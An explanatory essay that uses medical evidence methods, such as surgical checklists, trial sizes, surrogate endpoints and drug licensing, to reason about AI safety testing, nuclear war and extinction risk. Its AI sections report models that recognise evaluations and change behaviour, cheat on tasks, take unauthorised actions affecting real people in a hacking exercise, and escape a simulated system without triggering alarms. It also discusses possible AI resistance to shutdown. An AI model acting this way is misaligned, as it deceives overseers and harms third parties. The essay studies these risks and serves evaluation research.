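The World Health Organization (WHO) created a 19-item checklist for surgical teams, with items such as confirming the patient's identity. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* describes a test of the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, which Haynes and colleagues published in 2009. Deaths in hospital fell by almost half. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's health service began a national programme within weeks.

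Ontario provided a larger test. From July 2010 its government required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist, and all of them had adopted one by that September. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals before adoption with 106,370 afterwards.

| | Before checklist | After checklist |
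|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight WHO hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, eight WHO hospitals | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for deaths ran from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit but not with anything like the WHO result. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

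One reason for the clash is that both studies compared results before and after the checklist was introduced. That design can mistake the effects of other changes for effects of the checklist, such as new staff, healthier patients or extra care because researchers were watching. A chance improvement at one or two hospitals can also move the average of eight far more than the average of 101. The same design can hide a benefit, because teams that talk more about safety may record more complications. In Ontario the recorded rate of deep vein thrombosis more than doubled, from 0.03% to 0.07%, which may reflect more complete recording, since a checklist is unlikely to cause blood clots.

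Another reason is that "using the checklist" may have meant different things. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. Leape, who defended the Institute of Medicine's death toll, wrote an editorial about the study, and The Hospitalist reported his doubts under the title *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon pays no attention. Urbach and colleagues note that the only other studies with effects as large as the WHO's had added team training or a wider safety system.

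*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, reports mixed results elsewhere. In one American study it covers, deaths hardly changed. Wound infections fell from 24.1% to 11.5% after bowel surgery but rose from 7.4% to 13.9% after heart surgery, a rise that could be due to chance.

Unlike a drug, a safeguard that depends on people can be thorough in one place and a formality in another. If a government required every AI company to complete a list of safety checks, it could soon have reports of full compliance but still know little about whether the checks made anyone safer.

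### A rate of zero

Some hospitals have tried to change the whole organisation instead of one procedure, modelling themselves on nuclear power stations, air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations because they do complex, dangerous work with very few disasters. Their staff pay close attention to small failures and, in a crisis, defer to whoever knows most, regardless of rank. In one hospital programme based on these ideas, the rate of serious safety events fell to zero over nine years.

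That would be a remarkable success, but the measurement was weak. A serious safety event was a departure from the standard of care that reached the patient and did more than minor, temporary harm, so someone had to decide what the standard was and whether staff had departed from it. An event was counted only if someone reported it, a risk specialist saw it as a possible hazard, and the specialist asked the chief medical officer for an investigation. Doctors had no formal training in reporting and usually told a nurse instead.

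Because staff reports miss most harm, a rate of zero could mean either that patients were no longer being seriously harmed or that the harm was no longer getting through the reporting steps. The programme also combined several changes, so nobody can tell which helped.

### How large a trial has to be

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems, but it needs enough events to compare. Suppose a treatment halves the risk of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The number of people needed in each arm, meaning each of the two groups, is approximately:

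n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With these risks:

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.00015 ÷ 0.00005² ≈ 470,000

The trial would need nearly a million people, of whom about 47 would die in one arm and 24 in the other. In public health, the 1954 trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine approached that scale, randomising about 400,000 American children.

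The formula also explains the Ontario result. The study needed about 6,600 operations in each period to detect a halving of the death rate, and it had more than 15 times as many. But it would have needed about 294,000 in each period to detect a fall from 0.71% to 0.65%, nearly three times as many as it had.

A trial of a measure against extinction would have no comparison group, however long it ran, because the measure would affect all of humanity and there is only one world. When a programme affects everyone in a hospital, researchers can randomise hospitals, but here they would have to randomise whole worlds. To show that a measure had halved an annual extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, they would need to watch 470,000 worlds with the measure and 470,000 without it for a year. Even if the risk was 10% per century and the measure cut it to 5%, the trial would need about 430 worlds in each arm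 for a hundred years.

### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

When the outcome that matters is too rare or too slow to count, medical researchers often measure a substitute, called a surrogate endpoint, which they can observe sooner and expect to move with the real outcome. For example, they may measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes. Trials that use a surrogate endpoint can be smaller and quicker, but they depend on the assumption that the two outcomes move together, which can be badly wrong.

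Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors had reason to expect that they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. According to the final count in Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on one of these two drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

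The death rate was 8.3% among patients given the drugs and 3.5% in the comparison group, or about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. The organisers stopped this part of the trial early. Most of the additional deaths came from disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Fainting and non-fatal episodes of dangerously fast heartbeat were about equally common in both groups, so the drugs would have appeared harmless in a trial that counted only those events.

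The extra beats predicted death, but this did not make them a good substitute outcome, because a treatment can remove a warning sign without removing the danger, or can add a danger of its own. Only trials that measure both the substitute and the final outcome can establish that the substitute is reliable.

Even then, the answer may hold only for certain patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the CAST result too widely. The trial covered people who had had a heart attack six days to two years earlier, but doctors extended its conclusion to other heart diseases without direct evidence.

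### Safety tests as substitutes for catastrophe

AI companies test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, cheats on tasks or works around restrictions. The results are substitute outcomes when companies use them to judge the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a new training method halves the rate at which a model misbehaves in tests. The method may have made the model less inclined to misbehave or better at noticing what testers look for, and the scores could be identical in either case. Researchers in CAST learned that suppressing a sign had not removed the danger because they counted deaths, but nobody can validate an AI safety test by counting existential catastrophes.

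A substitute outcome can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that scores on safety tests often rise with a model's general ability. A company can then present a more capable model as a safer one.

Researchers can still check part of the chain, namely whether behaviour in safety tests matches behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models they studied did worse in the tests than in real use. The direction is reassuring, but any gap means that the scores do not directly measure real behaviour. The comparison is like checking whether blood pressure readings in a clinic match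 readings at home. Such a check is useful, but it does not show whether lower readings mean fewer deaths.

### Trials of AI-assisted harm

One question about AI that does suit a randomised trial is whether access to a model makes people better at causing harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have run studies of this kind. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend having some participants attempt a task with a search engine and other ordinary tools, while others also have the AI model. The model also attempts the task alone, to show whether the people contributed anything. The main result is people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it.

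Such a trial can be small because the units are individual people and researchers are looking for a large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing the trial to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase. If 5% of people could complete a task unaided and 25% could with AI, about 76 people in each group would be enough.

Vaccaro and colleagues find that existing studies often had too few participants or no proper control group, and used such different tasks that their results are hard to compare. A small study that finds no significant increase is weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that the Ontario study could not rule out a modest benefit. They therefore want researchers to state in advance how large an increase would be worrying, and to call a model safe only if the data exclude an increase of that size.

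The tasks themselves are substitutes, since asking volunteers to make a biological weapon would be unethical. Participants instead do something harmless that is supposed to require similar skills, and it is uncertain how well their performance predicts success at making a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues propose testing whether performance on one harmless task predicts performance on similar ones. That would be useful evidence, but researchers would still have to judge how well the closest harmless task predicts success with the weapon.

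Another problem is that a trial with people can take months, during which companies release new models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how a model's scores on cheaper automated tests relate to its effect on users, and running new trials mainly when the forecast is worrying. This is sensible, but the forecast then stands in for a trial result that is itself a substitute outcome. These trials also cover only misuse, not the danger that people lose control of a model that acts on its own.

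### Models that suspect a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before companies release them. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models' awareness of tests rose from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

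An AI system may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem with no close parallel in drug trials. Patients who know they are taking a new drug may feel better for that reason alone, and doctors may look after them differently, so researchers use blinding, which means hiding who has the drug and who has the placebo. But the drug itself has the same chemical effect inside a trial as outside.

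A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic linked such awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for other recent models. According to cheema, the company gave almost no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

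Hsu and Arnesen found that only telling a model it was being tested did not significantly change its score, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the score in opposite directions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, using a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version of the model, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line hinted at the purpose of the test, so this result may well be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

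A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

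Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model believed it was in a simulation.

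So a test score may be too good or too bad, and testers cannot correct it by subtracting a fixed amount. More realistic tests should help, and so should comparing test results with real use. But the July incident shows that a realistic test with live internet access can harm people who never agreed to take part.

### Licensing AI like a drug

Companies test a new drug in phases. In phase 1, they usually give it to 20 to 100 volunteers to look for a tolerable dose and obvious dangers. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to a few thousand patients, and a regulator then decides whether to allow its sale. A bad result in any phase keeps the drug from reaching more people.

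Regulators continue to monitor drugs after approval because even phase 3 trials are too small to reveal rare harms. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which could mean 10,000 injuries among 10 million users. Regulators collect reports from doctors and companies, and may require further trials. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

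Some people want similar rules for AI. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a safety review like the one for drugs before companies deploy AI widely, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency to license the most capable systems. A developer might need permission to move from its own tests to a small group of customers, and again before a general release. The developer would have to show that a model is safe, much as Rose wanted people who give preventive drugs to healthy people to show that the drugs are safe. Someone outside the company could also stop a release.

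Staged release is good at catching failures that are fairly common and survivable. Suppose a developer first lets a model carry out 10,000 tasks under supervision, then a million for selected customers, then a billion for the public. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks has a 63% chance of appearing in the first stage and is almost certain to appear by the end of the second. A failure that occurs once in 100 million tasks has only a 1% chance of appearing before the public release, during which it should happen about ten times. If each occurrence harms one customer, the developer can respond to the first by withdrawing the model, as Merck withdrew Vioxx, and prevent most of the others. Withdrawal would come too late if a single occurrence were enough to end civilisation.

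The calculation also assumes that each task carries the same risk at every stage. A painkiller does not become more dangerous to one patient because millions of others take it, but an AI system might become more dangerous per task after a wide release, which gives it more access and more copies that could act together. A model that recognised the early stages as tests might also behave well only until they ended.

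A model could be dangerous before it is released. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic discusses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and considers catastrophic harm from customers' use unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. A licence to sell a model would not cover internal use, so a regulator concerned with irreversible harm would have to act before the company used the model on its own projects, and perhaps before training. Anthropic reviews models before internal use, but that is the company's own procedure. With models that anyone can download, the difficulty comes after release, because no regulator can recall them.

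Licensing would also have drawbacks, and Wildavsky's objection to demanding proof of safety applies to it. Deciding what evidence the regulator should accept is a harder problem. A drug regulator that approves a treatment on a substitute outcome can ask for a later trial that measures deaths. An AI regulator would have to approve models on substitute outcomes that nobody could ever check in that way, and its approval might give people more confidence than the tests justified.

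Evidence that a model *cannot* do something is a stronger substitute outcome than evidence that it chooses not to, because a model that cannot escape from a closed computer system cannot cause a catastrophe that begins with an escape. Testers would still have to rule out deliberate underperformance. Evidence of inability is also becoming harder to obtain. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI tested whether Mythos 5.2 could break out of a weakly protected simulated system with the model's safeguards switched off. The model refused in 64% of runs, but 45% of the attempts it made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

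As models become more capable, a regulator would have to rely less on what they cannot do and more on how they behave in tests they may recognise as tests. The regulator could still refuse a licence because the evidence of safety was too weak, even without proof of danger. Whether the refusal was reasonable would depend on how much harm the model might do and how much people would lose by waiting.

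## Estimating the harm when the probability is unknown

Someone bitten by a stray dog in a country with rabies should get the vaccine at once, although nobody knows whether the dog had the disease. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, so doctors act on how bad the harm would be without waiting for a precise probability. Since 1962, groups of doctors have made much the same argument for preventing nuclear war, and some now make it about advanced AI.

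### A bomb on Boston

In 1961 the cardiologist Bernard Lown and about a dozen colleagues began meeting to study nuclear war. They founded Physicians for Social Responsibility, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published their papers in May 1962. The group assumed that a nuclear attack had happened and worked out its effects, without estimating how likely an attack was.

As Miller (2018) recounts in *Chain Reactions*, they simplified a US congressional committee's scenario in which a 20-megaton bomb explodes in Boston and an 8-megaton bomb explodes at an air base about 20 miles away. They had data from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and from Hamburg, where conventional bombs had started firestorms. They calculated that the larger bomb would destroy everything within 4 miles, including most of Boston's medical facilities. People in shelters up to 15 miles away would probably die too, when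 buildings collapsed on them or fires used up the oxygen.

Lown gives the medical arithmetic in *The Final Epidemic*, a chapter of his memoirs. About 10% of Boston's 6,500 doctors would be alive and uninjured, which left one for roughly every 1,700 injured people. If each doctor worked 20 hours a day and spent ten minutes on each patient, seeing everyone once would take two weeks:

1,700 × 10 minutes ≈ 283 hours

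283 ÷ 20 hours a day ≈ 14 days

They would have to do this without X-rays, blood or drugs, and mostly without beds. Lown's 12-year-old daughter had counted the hospital beds in the zones of blast, fire and radiation. Most of the fatally injured would die without seeing a doctor. More than a third of the survivors would die in epidemics over the following year.

Miller reports two million immediate deaths and one million injured, while Lown reports one million immediate deaths and 1.5 million injured, which would mean 2,300 patients per doctor rather than 1,700. The conclusion is nearly the same either way, because even if every doctor in Boston survived, each would have well over 100 injured people to treat and few working hospitals. A later analysis, *Medical Supply and Demand in a Post-Nuclear-War World*, suggests that a lack of fuel, power, transport and food might limit care more than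 a lack of doctors or beds.

Lown and colleagues concluded that no meaningful medical response was possible and that doctors therefore had to take up a new area of preventive medicine, "the prevention of thermonuclear war".

### Famine far from the bombs

The 1962 papers dealt with people near the explosions. In 2022 a team led by Rutgers University estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through starvation.

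The team started with the amount of soot that burning cities might send into the upper atmosphere. They used a climate model to calculate how much the soot would dim sunlight and cool the Earth, and two other models to calculate the effect on four major crops and on sea fish. They then converted the results into calories for each country. They assumed that international food trade would stop, that people would finish all stored food in the first year, and that they would eat half of the grain now fed to animals. Finally, they calculated how many people each country could keep alive on 1,911 calories a day if everyone else got no food.

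| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 larger weapons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

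Even the largest war does not cause human extinction in this model. The countries studied had 6.7 billion people in 2010, the year of the food data, and there would still be food for about 1.4 billion of them. Australia and New Zealand would do best.

The number of deaths also depends heavily on how people respond. With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now grown for animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food across the world. The estimate of 2.5 billion deaths in that scenario therefore depends on countries keeping their food to themselves. With 150 million tonnes, no amount of sharing would be enough. The team left out some factors that would reduce deaths, such as greenhouses and hardier crops, and some that would increase them, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser.

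### The dispute over soot

Smoke in the lower atmosphere disappears within weeks, mostly because rain washes it out, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, it can last for years. The famine estimates depend on how much smoke would reach the stratosphere.

Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, simulated a war between India and Pakistan in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They found slight, short-lived cooling, mainly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces their disagreement with a Rutgers group to how much soot and what kind of fire each group expects. The Rutgers group objects that Los Alamos modelled a suburb instead of a dense city, left out the moisture that helps smoke rise, and stopped its fire simulation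 after 40 minutes. Los Alamos later added enough fuel for a firestorm and still found little additional soot at high altitude.

Both sides cite forest fires. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–2020 reached the stratosphere and spread around the world, as the Rutgers team's models predict. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the table, and Reisner and colleagues point out that large forest fires have had limited effects on the climate.

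At the request of Congress, the National Academies reviewed the research in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), but did not decide who was right. The review found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and soot at the start of the causal chain and in people's behaviour at the end. Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that since the 1980s, scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly been on one side and those at universities and civilian agencies on the other. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in playing down the cooling, because a first strike is a less credible threat if its smoke would starve the attacker. That is a reason to check their models carefully, but doesn't show the models are wrong. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

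An online essay, *nuclear winter*, accepts that earlier studies probably overestimated the cooling but argues that uncertainty should make people more worried, because damage grows faster than cooling. The Rutgers team's figures don't support this for deaths. Each extra million tonnes of soot leaves about 54 million more people without food up to a total of 47 million tonnes, but only about 27 million more beyond that, since many have already starved. The argument works better for extinction, which only the most extreme cooling could cause.

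### What cannot be treated must be prevented

Prevention in public health has three levels. Primary prevention stops the cause, secondary prevention catches the disease early, and tertiary prevention limits the damage once someone is ill.

| | Stop the cause | Catch it early | Limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | Vaccinate against the virus behind it | Screen for abnormal cells | Operate, or give radiotherapy |
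| Nuclear war | Cut arsenals and avoid crises | Recognise a false alarm before anyone launches | Store and share food |
| Engineered pandemic | Restrict dangerous research | Find and isolate the first cases | Develop vaccines and protect isolated groups |
| Loss of control of AI | Don't build systems that people can't control | Notice dangerous behaviour while people can still shut the system down | No agreed method |

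The levels resemble the three layers of defence against extinction described earlier. When the third level, damage control, fails in medicine, a patient dies but doctors can go on to treat others, whereas damage control against extinction has to work before the last survivors die. It remains useful for a nuclear war or a pandemic, which would kill people over months or years, and is least useful against an AI system that has taken control and can resist correction. The second level depends on how much time there is. Rabies usually takes weeks to produce symptoms, but officers may have only minutes to recognise a false missile warning.

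Lown and colleagues relied on an old medical rule that doctors must prevent what they cannot treat. The rule is reasonable, but it doesn't show how to prevent a war. Supporters of nuclear deterrence also say they are preventing one, and an estimate of burn casualties in Boston cannot show whether deterrence or disarmament is the better way to do it.

The rule can also lead people to give up on the third level too early. Lown was proud that the 1962 papers had helped end an American craze for private fallout shelters, and wrote that there was "no place to hide". The calculations supported that claim for people within about 15 miles of a large explosion, whose shelters could have killed them, but not for people much further away. The famine research suggests that in some wars, sharing food could save more people than the bombs had killed.

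### Doctors against nuclear weapons

The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* at first refused the 1962 papers as political rather than medical, then changed his mind after reading them. Lown expected the Pentagon to rebut the papers, but it asked for reprints and asked whether the doctors would become consultants.

*The origins of Physicians for Social Responsibility* (Alexander, 2013) describes how the group faded in the late 1960s and revived in 1978. Soon afterwards, Lown and the Soviet cardiologist Yevgeny Chazov helped found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). Its message was still that nuclear war had no treatment. The American College of Physicians (1982) agreed in a position paper that no adequate medical preparation was possible. Within five years IPPNW had 145,000 members in 40 countries, and in 1985 it won the Nobel Peace Prize.

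After the Cold War the campaign turned to accidents. Forrow and Blair (1998) warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the risk of an accidental attack had grown, and called for all nuclear missiles to be taken off high alert. In 2007 IPPNW launched a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. That campaign won its own Nobel Peace Prize in 2017 for its work towards a treaty banning them, which none of the nuclear-armed states has joined.

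In 2023 the editors of leading medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *British Medical Journal*, published a joint editorial with members of IPPNW. In *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War*, Abbasie, Ali and colleagues (2023) cited the famine research and asked nuclear-armed states to take three immediate steps:

- promise never to use nuclear weapons first
- take them off hair-trigger alert
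- pledge not to use them in current conflicts

The editorial doesn't mention the dispute over soot, but its case doesn't depend on the largest figure, because it also gives an estimate of 200 million or more near-term deaths from a large war.

It is hard to tell how much the doctors achieved. Abbasie and colleagues credit IPPNW with helping to end the Cold War arms race. Lown recalls the White House asking Physicians for Social Responsibility to place newspaper advertisements for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. These accounts come largely from people in the movement, and nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone if the doctors had stayed silent.

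### From nuclear weapons to AI

In May 2023, a group of doctors and public health experts, some of them from International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), called AI an existential threat comparable to nuclear weapons in the 1980s, according to Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023). They wanted a moratorium on self-improving artificial general intelligence, according to *AI may pose 'existential threat,' physicians warn in BMJ* in Becker's Hospital Review.

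The British family doctor Richard Armitage developed the argument in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (2025). He divides the threats into misuse and misalignment. People might misuse AGI to shut down hospital systems, persuade the public to refuse vaccines or design new pathogens. A misaligned system would pursue a reasonable goal in a terrible way, for example by forcibly sterilising women so that none of them died in childbirth. It might also resist being switched off, and Armitage thinks people would probably be unable to stop it once it was autonomous enough. He wants health workers to form a coalition like International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) and to study AI's effects on health as rigorously as IPPNW studied those of nuclear weapons.

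In September 2026 Armitage and two other doctors, from the United States and Germany, founded Physicians for AI Safety. In *Physicians for AI Safety* (2026), Armitage, Khurana and Jentzen cite IPPNW as their precedent and the breach of an Australian health portal by an OpenAI agent as a reason to act now. They support independent testing, openness about incidents, and national and international rules, and they oppose deploying advanced AI without proven safeguards. According to a letter from Armitage that Deaton (2026) reproduces in *Physicians For AI Safety*, the signatories include Ira Helfand, a long-standing leader of IPPNW who co-wrote the 2023 editorial.

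Signatories endorse a single sentence calling for severe harm from AI to get the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. It closely follows the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, but that statement was about "the risk of extinction". The founders kept theirs short so that doctors could sign without accepting any particular forecast. The drawback is that readers can't tell from even a long list of signatures whether a doctor who signed is worried about chatbots giving bad medical advice or expects human extinction.

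### Measured harm and argued harm

The evidence behind the two campaigns differs. By 1962 scientists had studied the victims of two atomic bombs and measured the explosions of many hydrogen bombs, so Lown and colleagues could mark the area of destruction on a map of Boston and count the doctors and hospital beds inside it. The famine research relies less on direct observation, because nobody has seen a hundred cities burn, but the researchers could test their crop model against real harvests.

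Armitage's paper contains no new data, and nobody could make a similar calculation for the loss of control of AI. The paper's most important claim, that people could not regain control, is an assumption supported by argument and citations, whereas the doctors in 1962 calculated that treatment would be impossible. The incidents of 2026 are evidence that AI agents evade restrictions, but in those cases people did regain control.

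Health researchers could calculate more for some of the other threats. If AI helped someone make a pathogen with a given death rate and speed of spread, they could compare the number of patients with the number of hospital beds, much as Lown and colleagues did. They could also measure what happens to patients when a cyberattack closes a hospital. Doctors know a great deal about how such attacks affect people, but they have no special knowledge of whether AI will become capable of one or escape control.

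### The costs of precaution

The main objection to acting without a probability is that it could justify almost anything. Suppose a precaution costs as much as health care that would save 1,000 lives a year, and that it cuts the risk of some catastrophe by a tenth. It saves more lives than it costs if:

annual probability × 0.1 × deaths > 1,000

The annual probability of a nuclear war that kills five billion people has to be above 1 in 500,000 to justify the precaution. If Los Alamos is right about the soot and only the 360 million direct deaths count, the probability has to be above 1 in 36,000. Few people would put the risk of such a war that low, so a government could take the precaution without settling either the probability or the dispute over soot.

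The method doesn't work for extinction. If the loss includes the 10¹⁶ future lives Bostrom imagined, the probability only has to be above one in a trillion to justify a precaution. Almost any danger that someone can describe would meet that threshold, and so many precautions that contradict each other would be justified. For example, stopping AI research might prevent an extinction, but so might continuing it, if AI would help people stop an engineered pandemic.

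Precautions can also do harm, as the deaths from clofibrate showed. In 1976 an American soldier died of a new strain of swine flu, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people. No pandemic came, but the vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, in about one in every 100,000 people who received it.

Avoiding a danger can be harmful too. British and American authorities used to advise parents to keep peanuts away from infants at high risk of allergies. In a trial of 640 such infants published in 2015, 17% of those who avoided peanuts were allergic to them at age five, compared with 3% of those who ate them regularly. The advice had probably caused some of the allergies it was meant to prevent.

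One reply is that these examples support better precautions rather than none. In 1976 Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, wanted the government to stockpile the flu vaccine and use it only if the virus spread. That would have given most of the protection with almost none of the harm. Governments could also reverse a decision to take missiles off hair-trigger alert, although critics fear that a race to put them back on alert would make a crisis more dangerous. Independent tests of AI models would cost little compared with a ban and would produce information whether or not the models turned out to be dangerous.

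Another reply is that a society that postpones a technology can still adopt it later, whereas extinction is irreversible. This is a good reason to accept some delay, but Wildavsky's objection to "trial without error" applies to any demand for proven safeguards, including the one from Physicians for AI Safety.

A third reply is to ask for a credible mechanism and at least a rough probability before acting. Doctors already do this with rabies. They don't normally vaccinate someone bitten by a pet dog in Britain, because dogs there no longer carry the disease. Nuclear war easily meets both conditions. Many experts find the mechanism for advanced AI credible, but they disagree enormously about the probability.

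A government that divides its money between threats cannot avoid that disagreement. In October 2026, a *Lancet* commission of 37 experts compared 17 threats to health between 2025 and 2100, measured in years of healthy life lost. Nuclear war and the malicious use of AI ranked highest, according to *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026). Tobacco, another of the 17, kills about 8 million people a year, which at that rate would be 600 million by 2100. If only the 8 billion people alive today are counted, an extinction threat would need a probability of 7.5% over the same period to cause as many expected deaths.

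## Expert estimates and forecasts of extinction

Some questions in public health, like the probability of extinction, can't be answered by counting cases. People with salmonella seldom know which meal made them ill, so no register shows what share of infections comes from eggs or from chicken. To estimate such shares, the World Health Organization asked specialists, after testing them so that it could give more weight to those who did well. Most estimates of extinction risk also come from experts, but they usually haven't been tested in this way.

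### Testing the experts first

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the method. Before the real questions, each expert answers test questions whose answers the organisers know or can soon find out. For each one, the expert gives a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten, and a middle value that the true value is equally likely to be above or below.

Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. All ten true values fall inside Expert A's ranges, half of them above the middle value and half below. Only five fall inside Expert B's ranges, with two below and three above. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which is 0.55 for A and 0.014 for B. If their ranges are equally narrow, A gets 97.5% of the weight. (Narrowness counts because an expert could otherwise pass by answering "between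 0% and 100%" every time.) Now suppose A thinks that 20% of salmonella infections come from eggs, and B thinks 60%:

Simple average: (20% + 60%) ÷ 2 = 40%

Weighted average: 0.975 × 20% + 0.025 × 60% ≈ 21%

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, report that several studies have found that weighting experts' estimates by their performance on test questions is more accurate than simple averaging. They doubt that this method suits existential risk, because there are no past cases to use as test questions. Organisers could instead ask about AI milestones due next year, but nobody knows whether skill at those questions carries over to questions about the end of the century.

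Another approach is to improve the experts' answers instead of weighting them. In the Delphi technique, a facilitator collects estimates and reasons from a panel, circulates an anonymous summary, and lets everyone revise. Careful questioning can also help. Manheim, who had criticised earlier estimates of natural pandemics, asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they tended to reject the idea outright. When Manheim then asked what fundamental reason ruled it out and what properties such a disease would need, only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it in time, though none of the experts was willing to be quoted.

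### Sixty-seven estimates and ten methods

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. In 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, the number rested at least partly on opinion, without reference to a specific model, data or analytical argument. Beard and colleagues also rated ten methods on four criteria: rigour (how well a method uses the scarce evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles and reports doubt), accessibility (whether a small research group could carry it out) and utility (whether the result helps people set policy).

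| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (fault trees that allow for linked failures) | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
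| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting experts by performance | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi and similar panels | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

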